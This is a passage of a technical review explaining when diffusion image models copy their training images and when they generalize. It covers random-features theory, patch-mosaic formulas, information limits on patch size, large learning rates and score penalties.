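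Sampling paths can also meet the training examples at intermediate noise levels. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* traces copying to these levels, and the memorization that forms there can persist into the low-noise stage. The theorem on lazy models does little to rule this out, because it fixes the diffusion time at which the sampler starts and lets d grow. The collapse time t_C grows like ½ log d, so in the limit the whole run takes place below t_C, where a run from fresh noise falls between the noised training examples. But for 32,768 images of 1,024 pixels, t_C is about 1.95, so a sampler that starts at t = 3 begins above it. There, a point of fresh noise is as close to the noised training set as a noised training image is. A lazy network has almost no bumps at such high noise, but a network that had learned to tell the examples apart near t_C could steer the run towards one of them.

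### Two times proportional to n

U-Nets trained on CelebA start to copy training images at a time proportional to n, and the random-features theory also gives a memorization time proportional to n. This agreement supports the theory less than it appears to, because the theory's memorization time is when training and test loss separate, which in the U-Nets happens before the first copies. In the lazy theory, the losses separate after a time of order n, but copying takes longer than any power of d.

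The linear law for copying is compatible with the lazy theory because the experiments and the theorem take different limits. Bonnaire and colleagues kept the images at 1,024 pixels and varied n, whereas Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues let n and d grow together. In kernel training, each example's weight of 1/n in the loss slows every stage of fitting the region around it, provided that the examples are far enough apart not to interfere. At fixed d, even the last stage, when the model learns to pull in distant points, should therefore take time proportional to n, with a constant that depends on d. That constant is about 300 steps per training image for the CelebA U-Nets, but for a lazy, fully connected model it would be far too large for anyone to observe copies.

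The random-features model therefore explains the factor n in both events but predicts the constant only for the first. It cannot explain why a U-Net needs so few extra training steps to go from recognizing its noised training images to generating them from pure noise.

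## Which causes of generalization do random features leave out?

Slow learning of example-specific detail explains why a network copies training examples only late in training, but not why a U-Net produces convincing new faces before then, whereas a very wide fully connected network in the lazy regime would produce only Gaussian patterns. The random-features model leaves out convolutions, the finite size of each training step and, in most of the calculations, explicit regularization. All of these affect copying, and some could prevent it even with unlimited training.

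### Mosaics of training patches

A convolutional layer has a small local window. It also uses the same weights at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, a property called translation equivariance. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli calculated the score that minimizes the training loss among all local, translation-equivariant functions. Like the empirical score, it is an explicit formula containing the training set, so generating images with it requires no trained network.

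In the empirical score, one set of softmax weights applies to the whole image. Under locality, every pixel k has its own set:

w_i(k) ∝ exp(−‖x[k] − e^(−t) x_i[k]‖² / 2Δ_t),

where x[k] is the patch of the noisy image around pixel k, and x_i[k] is the patch at the same place in training image i. The best guess for pixel k is the average of that pixel over the training images, with these weights. At low noise the weights still concentrate on one training image, but distant pixels can settle on different ones, so a generated face can combine one person's eye with another's chin. Adding equivariance lets each pixel draw on patches from any position in any training image. Equivariance without locality allows only shifted copies of the training images.

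Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the reverse process converges, each final pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch closest to the patch around it. They call such an image a patch mosaic. Their smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Each generated pixel must have the majority colour of the patch around it. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick satisfy this rule, and there are about 4.9 million ways to arrange them in a 32 × 32 image whose edges wrap around, whereas the empirical score would return only the two training images.

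*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) applies the same reasoning to data made of discrete symbols. There are 2^1024 black-and-white images of 32 × 32 pixels but only 512 possible 3 × 3 patches, so a modest training set can cover the patches. The explanation weakens when the dataset is small or the patches are large, and a patch as large as the image recovers the empirical score.

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, U-Nets and ResNets, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and compared each network's images with those the formula produced from the same starting noise. The median r², which measures how well one image's pixels predict the other's, was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the best version of the formula in each case. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the reverse process, each pixel's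 update depends only on patches less than about five pixels wide, regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere in the image.

The researchers measured the patch size in the trained networks at each noise level and used the measured sizes in the formula, so the formula does not predict patch size. On CelebA, the formula in which patches keep their position matched the U-Net best, probably because the U-Net's windows can cover the whole image, while the ResNet's reach at most 17 × 17 pixels. Attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, weaken the match further. For a CIFAR-10 U-Net with attention, the formula's median r² was 0.77, against 0.48 for the empirical score. That network often seemed to cut a coherent object out of the mosaic and smooth the background.

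Locality complements the training-time account, because a U-Net only tends to be local. Baptista and Dasgupta trained U-Nets on just two 64 × 64 images, each a white square in a different corner. After 20,000 passes through the data, a network still generated some new images, but after 50,000 every sample matched one of the two originals. Networks with between about ten thousand and ten million parameters all ended up copying, the larger ones sooner. The architecture did not change during a run, so its locality cannot explain why a network stopped generating new images later in training. Random-features networks have no locality and still overfit late, so the delay does not require locality. Locality affects what the network generates before it overfits.

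A direct test would be to train a ResNet with 17-pixel windows and a U-Net of similar size on the same small set of faces. If restricted windows also delay copying, the ResNet should start copying after more training steps than the U-Net, or never.

### How much a patch reveals

Hunt and colleagues generalized the local formula to Bayesian information restricted diffusion (BIRD) models, which estimate each pixel from only a patch or other partial observation of the noisy image. They proved that the log n criterion for the collapse time holds for any such restricted view, so a model memorizes when its view carries more than log n of information about the clean image.

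The formula is easy to work out when pixels are independent with variance 1. A patch of L × L pixels then carries (L²/2) log(1/Δ_t) of information, so the largest patch that avoids memorization has

L² = 2 log n / log(1/Δ_t)

pixels. With 32,768 images, log n is 15 bits, and the limit depends on the noise as follows:

| Diffusion time t | Information per pixel | Largest safe patch | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
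| 1.95 | 0.015 bits | 1,017 pixels | 32 |
| 1 | 0.10 bits | 143 pixels | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 bits | 45 pixels | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 bits | 12 pixels | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 bits | 5 pixels | 2.3 |

At t = 1.95 the safe patch is the whole 32 × 32 image, which matches the collapse time for this dataset. At smaller t, the patch must shrink as the noise falls, and trained networks do narrow their windows during generation. Increasing the dataset to a million images would widen every patch by only 15%.

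The largest safe patch is usually the best one. In one of the team's tests, with equal amounts of noise and signal, 7 × 7 patches worked best. Patches 5 pixels wide removed noise poorly from both training and test images because they left out useful context. Patches 15 pixels wide restored the training image perfectly but did badly on the test image, because the softmax was effectively selecting the nearest training example.

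Neighbouring pixels in photographs largely repeat each other, so a patch of a photograph carries less information than the table assumes and can safely be larger. The patch a denoiser needs also grows with the noise. For images whose statistics look the same at every magnification, the needed and safe patch widths grow at the same rate, so the required dataset does not grow with image size. Natural images come close to this. The team estimates that log n must grow like the image width to the power ε, with ε typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If this held exactly with ε = 0.2, doubling the width would raise a requirement of 33,000 images to about 150,000, compared with about 10^18 for independent pixels. The estimate covers only the context that the best linear denoiser uses, so it is a minimum.

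Hunt's team tested the criterion by computing how widely the softmax weights spread over the training images for 5 × 5 patches. On two synthetic datasets, the spread shrank with the noise as predicted and vanished where the information reached log n. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, they could calculate only an upper bound on the information, and the measurements stayed close to it.

Here, "memorize" means that a pixel's weights have concentrated on one training image, which is narrower than its meaning in the experiments that count copies. The weights of different pixels can concentrate on different images, so a mosaic can be memorized patch by patch and still be a new picture, like the samples that Kadkhodaie's U-Net assembled from pieces of 100 bedroom photographs.

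### Networks in their first epochs

The local formula also describes networks with no built-in restriction to patches, provided they have not trained for long. Hunt and colleagues trained U-Nets with attention and diffusion transformers on four image collections and compared their outputs with those of BIRD models. The median r² peaked at about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the data, then slowly declined. They also trained each kind of model on two sets with no shared images. From the same starting noise, the two U-Nets, the two transformers and the two BIRD models all produced nearly the same picture.

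A transformer can compare any two parts of an image from the first step, so its early agreement with a local formula cannot come from convolutions. It more likely comes from the data, since the best linear denoiser for natural images relies mostly on nearby pixels at low noise, and networks tend to learn simple functions first. Locality would then be partly a product of training, and would describe the generalization phase rather than be a rival explanation for it.

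The decline after 30 passes could mean that the networks are learning long-range structure that the local formula leaves out, which would be an improvement, or that they are starting to depend on their particular training images. Tracking the two networks trained on separate sets would distinguish these explanations. If their outputs still agree with each other after departing from the formula, the networks are learning something about the true distribution. Garnier-Brun's team used a similar comparison to detect bias towards the training data before any copies appeared.

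Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that BIRD models cannot represent other biases from the architecture or from training, such as a preference for linear functions. Their criterion also omits training time. A BIRD model with a given patch size is on one side of the boundary between memorization and generalization from the start, whereas a real network can cross it during training.

### Learning rates too large for a steep score

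In the random-features theory, training takes infinitely small steps. Real training uses a finite learning rate η, and a large one can prevent the network from settling at some solutions. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. With λ = 100 and η = 0.01, the network reaches the minimum in one step. With η = 0.03, each step takes the network to the other side of the minimum and twice as far away. Gradient descent can settle only at minima with curvature below 2/η.

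Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, apply this to score matching for one-dimensional data and a two-layer ReLU network. They measure how jagged the empirical score is by the total amount by which its slope changes, and show that this grows at least like 1/t² as t goes to zero. A network that bends this sharply sits at a minimum with high curvature. They prove that, at low enough noise, a network cannot stably settle near the empirical score if

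η > 4,096 Δ_t / (e^(−t) n² g),

where g is the smallest gap between training points.

The theorem covers only extremely low noise, because one step of the proof requires the smallest gap g between points to be at least about eight times the standard deviation of the noise. For 20 points drawn uniformly at random from an interval of length 4, g is typically around 0.01, so t must be below about 10^(−6). Samplers normally stop before t gets that small, so the experiments matter more in practice.

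Wu and colleagues separated the effect of the learning rate from that of training time by reducing the number of passes in proportion as they raised the learning rate, which kept the product of the two fixed. Under the small-step theory, all the networks should then have reached the same stage of training, but they did not. With 10 training points in two dimensions, a learning rate of 0.05 gave samples close to the training points, while a rate of 2 gave samples resembling a Gaussian fitted to those points. The smoother result was better in this test because the true distribution was Gaussian, but a fitted Gaussian would be a poor model of photographs. The researchers say that their results do not guarantee better samples at larger rates.

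Random features cannot show this effect, because their loss is quadratic and its curvature is the same at every setting of the weights. The curvature in each direction is proportional to an eigenvalue of U, and is far larger in the directions of the true score than in those that cause overfitting. Any learning rate too large for the overfitting directions would therefore make the useful directions diverge first. In Wu's network, training also changes the first-layer offsets, so the curvature depends on the function the network represents and can be low for a smooth score and high for a jagged one.

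The two explanations differ on what happens if training never stops. If only limited training time prevents copying, every network large enough to copy will eventually do so, whereas the stability explanation implies that a network trained at a large learning rate never will. On CIFAR-10, Marion and Wu's results fell between these predictions. They trained U-Nets at four learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0004, near the rate at which training diverges, and compared them by training time multiplied by learning rate. Larger rates delayed overfitting on this scale and improved the best image quality reached before it, but had little effect once copying had begun.

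Part of this delay may be slower training rather than a barrier to copying. Marion and Wu note that, beyond a certain point, raising the learning rate no longer speeds up training in proportion, so networks at high rates may have learned less than the rescaled time suggests. The stability theory also describes where training ends up, but the improvements appeared before it got there. Marion and Wu regard architecture and optimization as complementary, but they used only U-Nets, so their experiments do not test how the two interact. A more decisive experiment would train a network at a high rate until its loss stops falling, then lower the rate. If copying started only after the change, the high rate would have been preventing it.

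### Penalties on the score

Engineers can also change the objective itself. Baptista and Dasgupta added a penalty on the squared size of the score, with strength c/Δ_t, which grows as the noise falls. The new optimum has a simple form:

s(x, t) = s_emp(x, t) · Δ_t / (Δ_t + c).

The arrows point the same way as those of the empirical score, but they no longer grow without limit at low noise. A deterministic sampler moving toward a single training example therefore stops short of it. For a process that adds noise without shrinking the data, the distance left at the end is √(c/(v + c)) times the distance at noise variance v. With c = 0.01 and v = 1, about a tenth of the distance remains.

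With 20 training points in two dimensions, c = 0.0001 gave samples that collapsed onto the data, while c = 0.01 and c = 0.1 did not. This result does not depend on training time, because the researchers used the exact formula instead of training a model. But it does depend on the low dimension. In an image of 1,024 pixels, the sample settles on a training example while it is still mostly noise, so the formula would return that example with leftover noise of standard deviation about √c. The penalty would then have almost the same effect as stopping the sampler early.

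Another method they tested replaces the denominator of the score, the density of the noised training set, with a constant c wherever that density is below c. This shrinks the estimated score vectors far from the data. With a suitable choice of c, the estimate approaches the true score as the dataset grows, but every sampling step uses the whole training set.

Penalizing a neural network's score during training also reduced copying on the same 20 points. Stopping training early or using a narrower network had a similar effect, so the experiment does not favour any one method. More importantly, the penalty multiplies the network's whole output at a given noise level by the same factor, including the part that belongs to the true distribution. That factor is 0.66 at t = 0.01 and c = 0.01. The spectral penalty that Urfin's team used avoids this because it mostly suppresses the slowly learned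 directions.

Explicit penalties cannot be the general reason that diffusion models generalize, since Wu and colleagues point out that models trained without them copy only moderately. The choice of output also matters. Baptista and Dasgupta compared networks that estimate the score directly with networks that estimate the noise, whose output they divided by √Δ_t to get the score. Estimating the noise produced samples closer to the training data at every network width and training time they compared. Dividing by √Δ_t makes the score grow steeply at low noise, so the network does not have to learn that part of the empirical score.
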